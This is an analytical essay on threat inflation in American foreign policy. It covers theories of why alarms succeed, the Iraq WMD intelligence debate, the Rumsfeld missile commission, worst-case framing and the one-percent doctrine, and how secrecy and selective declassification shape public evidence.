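Constructivists argue that a society learns what to fear from its history and culture. Britain has nuclear missiles that could destroy American cities, but Americans don't regard Britain as a threat. On this view an alarm succeeds when it fits what people already believe about their country and its enemies. But a scholar can say this of any alarm that succeeded. Constructivists would do better to predict that a country will react in much the same way to similar claims for decades, because identities change slowly. A sudden change in what people fear would then be evidence against their theory. Lauterbach, a political scientist who takes the constructivist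 side on Iraq, argues that American norms about the use of force shifted after September 11. But if norms can shift that fast, the people who pushed for the change may explain more than the culture does.

In domestic-political explanations, officials promote threats because alarm helps them win elections, budgets or arguments with rivals. If these explanations are right, warnings should grow louder before votes on funding, and each armed service should tend to see threats that it is equipped to fight. Overestimates that serve nobody count against these explanations. In late 1990, for instance, intelligence agencies forecast a long and bloody war with Iraq, which the White House did not want Congress to hear.

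Most scholars accept that several causes work together. An official can be frightened and also have a budget to defend.

### Who gains from alarm, and who pays

Benjamin Friedman makes the fullest argument from domestic politics in the Cato Institute chapter on the politics of alarm. He begins with the economist Mancur Olson's argument that large groups seldom organize to get something that would benefit everyone, because each member can leave the work to others. An accurate public picture of foreign dangers is one of these shared benefits.

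If the government spends $15 billion on a weapon to meet an exaggerated threat and 150 million taxpayers share the cost equally, each pays $100. Few taxpayers will spend months studying foreign missiles to save $100, but the company that builds the weapon, the service that will use it and the member of Congress whose district has the factory have reason to learn the subject and argue for the weapon. Their claims are also harder to check than claims about farm subsidies, because few people outside governments can afford spy satellites.

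In Friedman's theory, the size of the response to a threat depends on who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. The government will probably spend heavily if a few people benefit and everyone pays a little, but it may do very little if a few people would pay and everyone would benefit. Debate is most balanced when both sides have organized groups, and a threat that affects no organized interest will probably be ignored. Friedman adds that organizations are slow to promote dangers that would force them to change how they work.

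American power makes the imbalance worse. A century ago, a European government that misjudged its neighbors risked conquest. The United States has oceans on both sides, nuclear weapons and great wealth, and it has had no draft since the 1970s, so even a failed war costs most Americans little more than somewhat higher taxes or debt. Friedman compares the country to a rich shopper who hardly looks at prices. Leaders still have to justify their policies, and danger persuades the public better than anything else, so he thinks people in one of the safest countries in history constantly hear that they are at risk.

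Friedman also explains why the people who could correct exaggerated claims rarely do. Members of the congressional defense committees mostly compete over where to put bases and factories, and seldom attack the threat that justifies a colleague's project. Defense analysts who hope for a government job or a Pentagon contract find it safer to discuss how to meet a danger than whether it is serious. Presidents usually repeat the military's claims because contradicting them uses up time and political support. Since the Kennedy administration, each armed service has received about the same share of the defense budget, which gives it more reason to argue for a larger total than to question the threats another service cites. Before that custom began, the Army and Navy had more to gain by disputing the Air Force's missile forecasts, and they did so in 1960.

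Presidents sometimes have reason to play threats down, such as when they want to cut military spending. Eisenhower was trying to hold spending down when he resisted claims of a missile gap. A president arguing for war may exaggerate the threat from the enemy but minimize the dangers of the war itself, as Bush and Cheney did when they left out intelligence agencies' concerns about postwar Iraq.

The interest-group argument explains constant alarm in peacetime better than it explains a particular war. Weapons makers can sell aircraft without an invasion, and Friedman himself says that alarm rarely works and that wars impose heavy burdens that rouse opposition. Once an alarm has succeeded, it is also easy to find someone who benefited from it. A fairer test would identify the interested groups beforehand and check whether the loudest warnings come from them.

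Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) gives a different account of how narrow interests produce exaggerated fears. In his theory, groups that want different things trade support, and the resulting policy is more aggressive than any of them intended. Before the First World War, German landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which antagonized Russia. Industrialists and naval officers wanted a battle fleet, which antagonized Britain. The army wanted plans for a rapid offensive, which alarmed neighboring countries. Each group got its project by accepting the others', and Germany made too many enemies at once. Its leaders then defended all of these policies by warning that hostile powers were encircling the country, although the policies themselves had helped cause this. Snyder also argued that leaders can come to believe such myths after repeating them for long enough.

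The case for war with Iraq shows a trace of this bargaining. Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defense, said in May 2003 that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as "the one issue that everyone could agree on." Officials who wanted the war for different reasons could unite behind a single threat. But they all belonged to one administration, so this was much less of a bargain than the German one.

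Snyder was more hopeful about democracies than Friedman is. Voters pay for foreign adventures, and Snyder thought they would turn against leaders whose policies failed. Friedman expects most voters not to notice a cost that is small and widely shared.

### Kaufmann's five reasons

Kaufmann gives five reasons why the marketplace of ideas failed in 2002 and 2003. His most original is that the administration changed the question.

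Believers in the marketplace of ideas rely on the median voter, the person in the middle when everyone lines up by their position on an issue. Neither side can win without that voter, who would bear the burdens of a war and so has reason to examine the case for it. But this works only while people argue about one issue. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no voting rule that meets a few basic conditions of fairness can always turn people's preferences into a consistent group choice. The political scientist William Riker concluded from this that a side that keeps losing on one issue can win by raising another that splits the majority.

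Suppose 60 voters in 100 want to contain Saddam Hussein within his region and 40 want to overthrow him. The 40 could try to show that containment is failing, but most experts disagree. They can instead ask whether Hussein might attack American cities. If 20 of the 60 come to think he might, and care about that more than anything else, a majority of 60 will support war, although nobody has changed their mind about whether he can be contained in his region.

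Kaufmann believes this is roughly what happened. Before 2002 few experts doubted that American power could deter Iraq. The administration then presented Hussein as a madman who would attack the United States at almost any risk to himself. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings on Iraq between July and October 2002, and none questioned what officials said about his intentions or the nuclear threat. Patriotism made it hard to argue publicly that an enemy might be less hostile than he seemed. Kaufmann has no evidence that officials planned their campaign with Riker's theory in mind, but he thinks politicians find the tactic without the theory.

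The administration also controlled the intelligence. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programs before he defected in 1995. Officials cited him to show that Iraq had lied to inspectors but did not release his statement that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the Gulf War.

Kaufmann's third reason is the president's authority. On domestic policy the White House competes with Congress, the courts, churches and unions, but on national security nobody else has equal standing. Officials could therefore dismiss critics who had better evidence. When the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency disputed the nuclear claims in March 2003, Cheney called him "frankly" wrong on television and said his agency had always underestimated Iraq. Kaufmann points out that the agency had been more accurate than its alarmist critics since the 1980s.

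The opposition, the press and outside experts might have corrected the claims, but they were weak or divided. Many Democrats accepted that a direct attack was possible, and the rest could not oppose the war without splitting their party. Reporters relied on officials. One study found that of the 393 sources American television networks quoted on Iraq in two weeks in early 2003, more than half were American officials and only 4 percent were Americans who expressed any skepticism. When independent experts objected, pro-war think tanks could supply other experts to contradict them, and most viewers could not tell which were better qualified.

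The last of the five is the atmosphere of crisis after September 11. Kaufmann stresses the other four because they are built into American politics and could produce the same failure again.

### Did September 11 leave critics without an argument?

Ronald Krebs, another political scientist, thought Kaufmann had the emphasis backward. Krebs and Kaufmann (2005) offered competing explanations in *Selling the Market Short?*. Nexon (2005) quotes the core of Krebs's case in *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?*.

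Krebs argues that September 11 made ordinary Americans unusually receptive to warnings about Iraq. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall one like it, and everyone could recall the attacks. Frightened people also pay more attention to what could happen than to how likely it is. An Iraqi attack on the United States was improbable even by the administration's estimate, but after September 11 Americans could easily imagine one. Krebs concludes that the president's position in the American system had little to do with the administration's success.

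Politicians who might have led the opposition had a reason to stay silent even if they doubted the claims. In Krebs's view, the attacks had left them with no reply that the public would accept. They could hardly call Hussein a minor figure, because both parties had described him as a serious threat for years. If they said he could be deterred, the administration would answer that he might arm al-Qaeda, and if they said he probably had no nuclear program, the public would worry that he might have one. Krebs calls this "rhetorical coercion", in which one side arranges the argument so that its opponents have no acceptable reply.

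Nexon broadly agreed with Krebs but saw a danger of circular reasoning in concluding, from the fact that the administration silenced its opponents, that no opposition could have succeeded. The Democrats may have been badly organized, or have missed an argument that would have worked. Nexon also suspected that some Democrats had been frightened in the same way as the public, in which case Krebs did not need a separate explanation for them.

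Kaufmann's answer rests on reasoning he set out in 2004. The September 11 attackers had no connection to Iraq, so fear alone cannot explain why Americans went to war there. Somebody had to turn that fear toward Hussein, and the president was best placed to do it. The timing supports Kaufmann, because public support for an invasion fell from late 2001 until August 2002 and recovered only after the administration began its campaign. Krebs can reply that the campaign worked because the fear was still there. I think the two claims are compatible, but they leave open whether a president could have won support for the same war without an attack, and Kaufmann conceded that nobody can tell from a single case.

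### Silence and patriotism

In *Militarized Patriotism*, Cramer (2007), one of the editors of the 2009 volume, attributes the failure of debate over Iraq to pressure to be patriotic, rather than to the president's powers or public fear after September 11. She argues that most politicians opposed the war in early 2002 but kept quiet, and then lost the fight over the resolution authorizing it because of this pressure. She traces the pressure to two norms of the Cold War, when the United States developed what she calls a militarized political culture. One norm discourages debate about national security, and the other encourages Congress to defer to the president on going to war. She considers this kind of patriotism undemocratic.

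Cramer and Krebs agree that many opponents were silent without being convinced. If they are right, Kaufmann's account of a majority that changed sides is at best incomplete. They disagree about when the silence began. If Cramer is right, deference should appear long before 2001, and there is some evidence that it does. *Patriot games* (Payne 2008) describes a study by the sociologist Steven Clayman and colleagues of more than 4,600 questions that reporters asked presidents at press conferences between 1953 and 2000. Reporters held back from challenging the president about twice as often on foreign or military subjects as on domestic ones, in peace as well as in war, a pattern that September 11 cannot have caused. The researchers could only guess at the reason, suggesting that reporters might be patriotic, as Cramer would expect, or might lack independent information, as Kaufmann would.

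The first war with Iraq is harder for Cramer to explain. In January 1991 the Senate approved it by only 52 votes to 47, although the Cold War norms were decades old by then. According to Payne's summary of her argument, the militarized culture receded somewhat in the Vietnam era, and the effects of that might have lasted until 1991. If so, something must have revived the culture by 2002, and September 11 is the obvious candidate. Cramer might also reply that the quick victory of 1991 taught politicians that voting against a popular war could hurt them politically.

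Crawford and Lutz (2025) have since made an argument close to hers. They contend that preparing for war itself weakens democratic culture, because fear of foreign militaries makes people less willing to listen to others and more willing to let the government centralize power.

### Beyond Iraq

Cavanaugh (2007), in *From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD*, compares Iraq with early estimates of the Soviet threat and with the escalation of the Vietnam War. In all three cases, an administration had to persuade Congress and the public that national security required its policy. It told them things that differed markedly from what it knew in private, making its policy seem likely to succeed or the alternatives seem dangerous and impractical.

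Two of these cases came long before 2001, so September 11 cannot be a general explanation. A broader version of Krebs's argument might still hold, because earlier presidents could also point to shocks, such as the outbreak of the Korean War in 1950 and the reported attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964. Kaufmann's argument about presidential power fits all three cases. But Cavanaugh studied alarms that succeeded, and successes alone cannot show why other alarms fail.

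The missile gap is a useful comparison because the president was arguing against the exaggerated threat. Eisenhower controlled the intelligence and had commanded the Allied armies in Europe, yet he could not convince his critics that there was no gap. Kaufmann could answer that Eisenhower never used his full advantage, since he kept the U-2 secret. Still, the episode suggests that a president's authority helps him more in raising an alarm than in calming one. Friedman's and Cramer's arguments can explain the difference, since few organized groups benefit from reassurance and a senator who says the country is too weak runs little risk of seeming unpatriotic. Kaufmann noticed the same asymmetry in the 2002 debate, when prominent Democrats preferred to criticize Bush for doing too little.

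Kaufmann asked scholars to test his explanation on failed alarms, on democracies with weaker executives and on dictatorships. Katz (2017), in *When Democracies Choose War*, extends the study of the marketplace of ideas to France's war in Indochina, Britain's in the Falklands and Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon. Snyder's German case already shows that a country can talk itself into danger without a strong democracy or an American-style presidency. Mueller (2005), in *Simplicity and Spook*, argues that Americans have commonly exaggerated foreign threats since at least 1945, so the exaggeration about Iraq was hardly unusual. But if Friedman is right that alarm rarely works, Iraq was unusual in that the exaggeration led to war.

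In 2004 Kaufmann wrote that it would count in favor of the marketplace theory if the toll of the Iraq war made Americans warier of military adventures for a long time. Friedman later reported that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had produced a strong anti-war shift in public opinion. That fits Snyder's modest claim that democracies correct their mistakes after experiencing the results. But Friedman attributes such backlashes less to a war's toll in lives and money than to how controversial it was. If he is right, public argument did have an effect, but years too late to prevent the invasion.

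## How does worst-case framing turn a possibility into a forecast?

Officials who want to alarm people seldom have to invent evidence, because they can take the most dangerous outcome an honest estimate allows and present it as the one to expect. This worst-case framing is hard to catch because the frightening figure does appear in the estimate, and because preparing for the worst is often sensible.

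A possibility usually becomes a forecast in steps, and different people may take each one. An analyst reports a range of outcomes, some of them conditional. An advocate then quotes the top of the range. As the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out, any range lets people choose its highest or lowest number for political reasons. A speechwriter turns "could" into "will" and leaves out the conditions. The result is a forecast based on what the adversary is able to build rather than what it has decided to build.

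President Donald Trump presented a possibility as a forecast in his February 2026 State of the Union address, when he said Iran was working on missiles that "will soon reach" the United States. The year before, the Defense Intelligence Agency had said that Iran could have a militarily viable ICBM by 2035 if it decided to pursue one. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump claims Iran working on missiles that could hit US* (2026) put the longest range of Iran's missiles at about 1,850 miles and the distance to the continental United States at more than 6,000.

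Three people familiar with the intelligence told Reuters that it did not support the claim (Landay, Pamuk and Slattery, 2026). Others told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that no intelligence suggested Iran was then pursuing an ICBM to hit the United States. Outsiders cannot check these anonymous accounts, but they can see that Trump's claim went beyond the public assessment. The United States attacked Iran four days after the speech.

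### Five years from a decision

In 1995 American intelligence agencies forecast that neither Iran nor any other country outside the established nuclear powers would be able to hit the continental United States with a ballistic missile in the next 15 years. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, led a review that found "no breach of the integrity of the intelligence process," according to PBS. Republicans in Congress still thought the agencies were complacent, and Congress created a commission of nine outsiders to reassess the threat. Donald Rumsfeld chaired it, and Paul Wolfowitz, who had taken part in Team B, was a member.

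Critics of the 1995 forecast had some grounds for their criticism. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, suggested in *The Rumsfeld Commision Corrects Faulty Assesment* that the Clinton administration had framed the question to get a reassuring answer. The forecast did leave out Alaska and Hawaii, the states closest to North Korea.

In its *Executive Summary* (1998), the Rumsfeld Commission judged that a country whose missile industry was based on the Scud, a short-range Soviet missile, could first fly an ICBM within about five years of deciding to do so. Washington might not know of the decision for several of those years. The commission thought Iraq, which had lost much of its equipment, would need up to ten years once the United Nations lifted its controls.

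The Rumsfeld Commission made a stronger claim in its lead conclusion, that North Korea and Iran would be able to "inflict major destruction on the U.S." within the same five years. But a first flight does not give a country a working weapon, because a warhead must also survive the heat of reentering the atmosphere and land near its target.

The five years counted from a decision to build the missile, and nobody outside the two governments could say when or whether they had made that decision. A commissioner included this condition when summarizing the findings at a hearing, in testimony published by Iran Watch. The Heritage Foundation left it out, writing that a Third World country could develop and deploy such a missile "in as little as five years." According to *The New Missile 'Threat' Gap* (Keeny, 1998), supporters of a national missile defense immediately hailed the report as establishing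 a "clear and present danger."

The commissioners were partly responsible for this reading because they wrote that North Korea and Iran were each "even now pursuing" the means to threaten American territory directly. *Rumsfeld Reprise* (Thielmann 2003) argues that such language made it seem as if the five years had already started. Thielmann had run the State Department intelligence office that covered missile proliferation, and his bureau had publicly dissented from the more alarming view. Rumsfeld told Congress that "we need to assume that there may be no strategic warning." A planner can reasonably adopt that assumption, but it doesn't show how likely a surprise is.

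The commissioners' unanimity made the report hard to challenge, because leaders of both parties had nominated them, although Republicans chose six of the nine, and they disagreed about how to respond to missile threats. But people can easily agree that a threat is possible even when they disagree about how likely it is.

### "Could" ahead of "likely"

On August 31, 1998, six weeks after the commission reported, North Korea launched its Taepo Dong-1 rocket. American intelligence had known about the rocket but not about its third stage. That stage failed and the rocket's satellite never reached orbit, but the launch seemed to confirm the commission's warning about surprise.

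American agencies paid more attention to the worst case in their next full estimate, summarized in the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999). They set out what countries "could" do as well as what they were likely to do. Some of their analysts objected that this gave too much credence to "developments that may prove implausible."

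The agencies began their assessment of Iran by saying that it could test an ICBM with a payload of several hundred kilograms between about 2005 and 2010, with Russian help. Most analysts thought it could test one with a lighter payload within a few years. All of them could accept the word "could", but they disagreed widely about what was likely. Some thought Iran would probably test an ICBM before 2010, while others put the chance at less than even by 2015.

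This disagreement appears in the key points, directly below the claims about what Iran and Iraq could do, not buried toward the end of the summary as Thielmann writes. He is right that the claims about what they could do came first. He also inadvertently shows how easily conditions get lost when he quotes the agencies' view that Iraq could test a light ICBM "in a few years" but leaves out the end of the sentence, "if it began development now."

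The agencies also began counting a missile as a threat from its first flight test instead of its deployment, because a country might threaten to use a missile after testing it once. That was a reasonable argument, and they openly said that the change moved their dates a few years earlier. But some of the apparent growth in the danger since previous estimates came from the new definition. In 1960 a change of definition had lowered the forecast of Soviet missiles, and senators had suspected a trick.

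In September 1999 the Carnegie Endowment called the estimate "sober" and "balanced," but warned that people pushing political agendas might overlook important findings, including that the number of Russian missiles would fall dramatically. Thielmann calculates that the agencies expected the total ballistic missile threat to shrink by thousands of warheads by 2015, although this was hard to see from the key points.

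The table compares the forecasts with what followed.

| Country | Rumsfeld Commission, 1998 | Agencies' estimate, 1999 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | ICBM within about 5 years of a decision | larger Taepo Dong-2 probably tested in 1999; ICBM threat most likely by 2015 | Taepo Dong-2 first flew, and failed, in 2006; satellite in orbit in 2012; first ICBM test in 2017 |
| Iran | ICBM within about 5 years of a decision | views on a test ranged from likely before 2010 to less than an even chance by 2015 | satellite in orbit in 2009; no ICBM by February 2026 |
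| Iraq | ICBM within 10 years of the end of UN controls | views on a test ranged from likely before 2015 to unlikely before 2015 | no ICBM; the United States invaded in 2003 |

By the summer of 2003, none of the three countries had flown a missile even 3,000 kilometers, about half the range of an ICBM. The commission's defenders could reply that the countries had not yet decided to build an ICBM. But that reply would make the five-year forecast almost impossible to disprove, and it would contradict the commissioners' claim that both governments were already pursuing the capability. Thielmann concludes that the commissioners were wrong about the countries' intentions, how fast they could work, or both.

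The commissioners were right that North Korea would eventually build an ICBM, but it took 19 years. Their forecast about Iran has held up less well. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, told PolitiFact that American intelligence agencies had been saying since the mid-1990s that Iran might have an ICBM in a decade. The forecasts about Iraq can't be fairly tested because of the invasion.

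In 1999, agencies reviewed their 1994 forecast for North Korea and found errors in both directions. They had expected test flights years too early, but they had underestimated what the Taepo Dong-1 could do because they had not foreseen its third stage.

### Four cautious guesses

Analysts can produce an extreme figure without wanting to alarm anyone if they multiply several cautious assumptions. Suppose an analyst estimates how many warheads a country could build by multiplying the number of factories, the missiles each builds in a month, the months of production and the warheads on each missile. For each number she uses her 90th percentile, a value she thinks the truth has only a 10 percent chance of exceeding. She may believe that her answer also has a 10 percent chance of being too low, but if her four uncertainties are independent, the chance is about 0.5 percent.

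The calculation is easiest on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition. If her uncertainty about each number follows a bell curve on this scale, with the same standard deviation, σ, then each 90th-percentile assumption lies 1.28σ above the middle of its curve. The four together lie 4 × 1.28σ ≈ 5.13σ above the middle. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only √4 × σ = 2σ. Her answer is therefore 5.13 ÷ 2 ≈ 2.56 standard deviations above the middle, and the truth would exceed it about once in 190 tries.

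If an analyst multiplies four cautious figures, each twice her best guess, the final number is 16 times her best guess. The 90th percentile is four times her best guess, so she has overstated the figure she meant to report by a factor of four, although each assumption was defensible on its own.

This result depends on the four numbers being independent. If the analyst bases them all on one belief, such as that Moscow wants superiority, they will tend to be wrong together. In the extreme case where they always move together, the truth exceeds her answer 10 percent of the time, as she supposed. She is then no longer exaggerating by accident, but her whole estimate depends on that one belief.

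Cold War forecasts of a bomber threat also combined several assumptions. Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that American analysts expected Soviet medium bombers to extend their range by refueling in the air. In 1954 they forecast 850 tanker aircraft by 1959, although the Soviet air force had no experience with it. The Soviets acquired about 70. The forecast was too high because analysts assumed that the Soviets wanted many tankers, could build them and could train the crews.

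An analyst can avoid the problem by combining whole ranges instead of their upper ends and then reporting how likely each result is. The CIA's *Notes on Intelligence Estimates* similarly says that an estimate should give the enemy's capabilities and, where the evidence allows, the relative probability that the enemy will use them.

### When it pays to prepare

Planners have good reason to consider unlikely disasters, because a precaution is worth buying when the probability of a loss multiplied by its size is greater than the cost of preventing it. Suppose an attack that would cost $500 billion has a 2 percent chance of happening, and a $5 billion safeguard would stop it. The expected loss is 0.02 × $500 billion = $10 billion, twice the price of the safeguard, so the government should buy it. The safeguard would be worth buying at any probability above 1 percent. If it worked only half the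 time, the government would break even at 2 percent.

A defense secretary who asks Congress for this safeguard is making a sound request. If he also tells Congress that the attack will happen, he is making a false claim, because an attack with a 2 percent chance of happening will probably not occur. The false claim would justify much larger measures. If the attack were certain, a $100 billion war that prevented it would save a net $400 billion. At 2 percent, the government would be spending $100 billion to avoid an expected loss of $10 billion.

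Vice President Cheney reportedly made it a rule of policy to respond to a possible threat as if it were certain. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind describes a November 2001 meeting about reports that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. By Suskind's account, Cheney said that if there was even a 1 percent chance of this, the government had to respond as if it were certain.

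In Cheney's defense, he was talking about what to do and did not claim the danger was certain. A nuclear explosion in a city would be so terrible that even a 1 percent chance of one deserves a very large effort. But treating 1 percent as 100 percent multiplies the expected loss by a hundred, which would justify almost any response. Cheney's rule can also require opposite policies. The 2002 intelligence estimate had warned that Saddam Hussein might help al-Qaeda carry out an attack if he were desperate. Under the rule, a 1 percent chance that he would arm terrorists in peacetime would have required an invasion, and a 1 percent chance that an invasion would make him do it would have forbidden one.

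The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a similar objection to precautionary rules in general, since the precautions carry risks too. In "Probability Neglect" (2002), he tries to explain why people accept such rules. He argues that when a danger arouses strong emotion, people think about how bad the outcome would be and give little thought to how likely it is. He cites an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in which the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. To avoid losing $20 at the same odds, the payments were $1 and $18. A laboratory shock is very different from a war, but the results fit Krebs's account of how Americans reacted to warnings about Iraq after September 11.

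Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and two colleagues replied to Sunstein's wider argument in a 2006 review. They argued that people's fears reflect their values and culture as well as errors about probability, so a democracy should not simply leave decisions about risk to experts. A country may reasonably decide to spend more on preventing a terrorist attack than on preventing an equally deadly accident, but its values cannot make the attack more likely.

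Another reply is that nobody can measure the chance of nuclear terrorism, so a figure like 2 percent is only a guess. Sunstein accepts that guarding against the worst outcome can be sensible when it would be catastrophic and its odds are unknown. Planners should then say that they do not know the probability, since not knowing it gives them no grounds for saying that the attack will happen.

### The cost of over-insurance

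Garthoff traces the habit of assuming the worst to the start of the Cold War. In his account, nobody asked directly whether policy should deal with the most likely Soviet threat or the most dangerous one. That choice belonged to policymakers, but intelligence officers often made it for them by leaning toward the worst plausible case. They thought underestimating the threat could lead to defeat, while overestimating it would only lead to "over insurance." From 1946 to 1952 they usually placed the worst case one and a half to two years ahead, and it stayed that far ahead as the years passed.

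Unlike buying insurance, arming against a worst case can make it more likely. If one country builds missiles against an exaggerated threat, its rival may build more in reply and make the forecast look correct. Garthoff thinks American analysts rarely recognized that Soviet forces and plans were partly a response to American ones.

Policies designed for a worst case can also work badly against a lesser threat. *Estimating Intentions in an Age of Terrorism* (2005) makes this point in revisiting ten fallacies that Garthoff listed in 1978. Thielmann thinks this happened with missile defense. He says the Rumsfeld Commission and the North Korean launch gave the program a huge impetus and a reason to leave the 1972 treaty limiting such defenses, which the United States did in 2002. Money and attention then went to distant ICBMs instead of terrorism and the shorter-range missiles that already threatened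 American forces. He opposed that policy, but the missiles North Korea and Iran had in 2003 were the shorter-range ones.

An exaggerated threat can make a country give up too easily. A writer at Lawyers, Guns & Money, an American political blog, generally defends worst-case estimates but notes that the French vastly overestimated German strength in early 1940 and made mistakes that led to their collapse. The British also overestimated the Japanese in 1941 and 1942, and surrendered positions they could have held.

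Realists have a good argument for planning around the worst case, since nobody can be sure what a rival wants. *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* supports them, arguing that neither a state's domestic character nor its behavior reliably reveals its intentions. But a government that accepts this has no more reason to say the rival will attack than to say it won't.

In April 1950 the CIA judged that Soviet leaders would not necessarily attack even if they had 200 atomic bombs. The military intelligence offices and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, and two months later the CIA abandoned the judgment under pressure. Garthoff called the original judgment sensible decades later. The estimate of Soviet bombs was somewhat too high, but the dissenters argued mainly about what Soviet leaders would do with them.

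## What does secrecy do to evidence about a threat?

When officials publicly cite evidence of a threat but keep that evidence secret, outsiders cannot check the claim, officials can release only the parts that help them, and people may trust the claim more because the evidence is secret. By contrast, the 1999 missile estimate was published, so anyone who read it could see when a politician had left out its conditions.

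Outside inspectors recognized the Niger papers as forgeries once they could read them, but nobody outside the government could examine Curveball's reports. In June 2004, more than a year after the invasion, the CIA released a copy of the 2002 NIE on Iraq with text on only 14 of its 93 pages, according to the National Security Archive. Secrecy can also hide reassuring evidence, as it did when Eisenhower kept the U-2 flights secret.

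### Five reports out of ten

Officials can mislead people with secret reports that are all genuine. Suppose a government holds ten independent reports on whether a rival is building a weapon. An alarming report is twice as likely to turn up if the weapon exists, and a reassuring one is twice as likely if it does not. Five reports are alarming and five are reassuring, so they cancel out, and someone who began at even odds should still be at even odds after reading all ten.

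If officials publish only the five alarming reports, a reader who takes them for the whole file will double the odds five times, from even to 32 to 1, or about 97 percent. A reader who knew that there were ten reports, and that officials had published every alarming one, could work out what the other five contained and return to even odds, but the number of reports is usually secret too.

### Two versions of one estimate

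The CIA delivered the classified estimate on Iraq to Congress on the evening of October 1, 2002, according to the Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite*. Members wanted a public document they could cite in the debate on war, and on October 4 the CIA issued an unclassified white paper.

The white paper was only partly drawn from the estimate. *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, a Los Angeles Times account of the Senate Intelligence Committee's findings, reports that the National Security Council requested a white paper in May, and that officials later merged the unfinished paper with declassified parts of the new estimate.

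The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces the classified judgments that the White House released in July 2003. The table lists four of them beside the public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002).

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper, key judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical stockpile | "little specific information"; probably at least 100 metric tons, possibly 500 | "probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |
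| Drones | probably for biological agents; the Air Force's intelligence chief disagrees and gives his reason | "most analysts believe" they are probably for biological agents |
| Aluminum tubes | most agencies say centrifuges; the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) disagree | most specialists say centrifuges, "but some believe" conventional weapons |
| Attacks on the United States | Iraq is holding back for now; low confidence about whether it would attack | no such judgment; the words "potentially against the US Homeland" added to a sentence on biological weapons |

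The drafters admitted that analysts disagreed about the tubes and the drones, but they hid who the doubters were. Readers would weigh "some believe" very differently if they knew that, on the tubes, it meant the department with the government's main nuclear experts. On the drones, the Senate committee pointed out that the Air Force, which had doubts, had primary responsibility for the technical analysis.

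The drafters also cut "we judge" and "we assess" from five major findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004). "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" became a flat statement that Iraq had them. Intelligence officials told the committee's staff that they had made the cuts "purely for stylistic reasons," because the paper would speak for the whole government and "we" no longer fit. Style could explain dropping "we," but "intelligence agencies judge" would have kept the doubt. Style does not explain why they dropped the admission about the chemical stockpile. A committee aide said that neither George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, nor the official who had overseen the estimate could explain who added the words about the American homeland.

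Senator John Rockefeller slightly overstated the case when he said the changes made for the public white paper "broke all in one direction." The Carnegie Endowment lists several alarming passages that were also removed, including a judgment that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. Another referred to clandestine reporting about chemical purchases, and the CIA may have cut it to protect its sources. The full text of the white paper also kept the range of 100 to 500 tons and conceded that specific information on many of the programs was missing, which it blamed on Iraqi concealment. Still, readers of the public version did not see the confidence levels or the names of the dissenting agencies, which they most needed to judge the rest.

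Prados (2008), in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, compares the final paper with the July 2002 draft and finds that every change strengthened the charges against Iraq. Some of these changes could reflect the National Intelligence Estimate, which the agencies wrote between the two versions. But Prados also finds that the changes closely match comments from the Pentagon's policy office, which is better evidence that officials shaped the paper to suit the administration.

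Congress did get one omitted judgment released before it voted. In a letter signed by its deputy director, the CIA declassified its view that Iraq was for now stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States, but would be less restrained if it thought an American invasion was inevitable. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper that printed the text, administration officials replied that the letter did not contradict the president. They cited another line, that Hussein would become more likely to use his weapons as his arsenal grew. Both sides could quote the agencies, but only from passages the CIA had chosen to release.

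### Who read all 92 pages?

Few members of Congress read the full estimate, though all of them could have. Aides responsible for guarding the copies told the Washington Post in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the five-page summary. *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, a 2007 article in The Hill, reported that 22 of the senators who had voted said they had read the whole document, while the offices of 38 said the senators had not or could not recall.

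No one can establish how many senators read the evidence before voting on the war. A spokeswoman for the Senate Intelligence Committee's chairman said no record existed, and a former committee aide was certain the number was below ten. In the FactCheck.org article *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, Jackson suspects that the 22 senators who said they had read it is an inflated count, because by 2007 it was embarrassing to admit voting on a war without reading the evidence.

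Reading the estimate did not always change minds. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, found it "pocked with dissent" and voted against the war. Pat Roberts, a Republican on the same committee, read it and came away believing that Iraq had the weapons. Senators could find the main doubts without reading all 92 pages, since the classified key judgments included the dissents by the Energy Department and INR.

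The more serious problem was that many senators relied instead on the people making the case for war. John Kerry, who voted for the war, said he had read the summary and heard the rest "straight" from senior administration officials in personal briefings. Senators who had read the full estimate could not quote its secret parts in open debate, so the public heard little of what had persuaded Graham.

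### Does a secret label make a claim more convincing?

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on whether people use secrecy as a rule of thumb for judging quality. In the first, participants making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to information described as secret than to information described as public.

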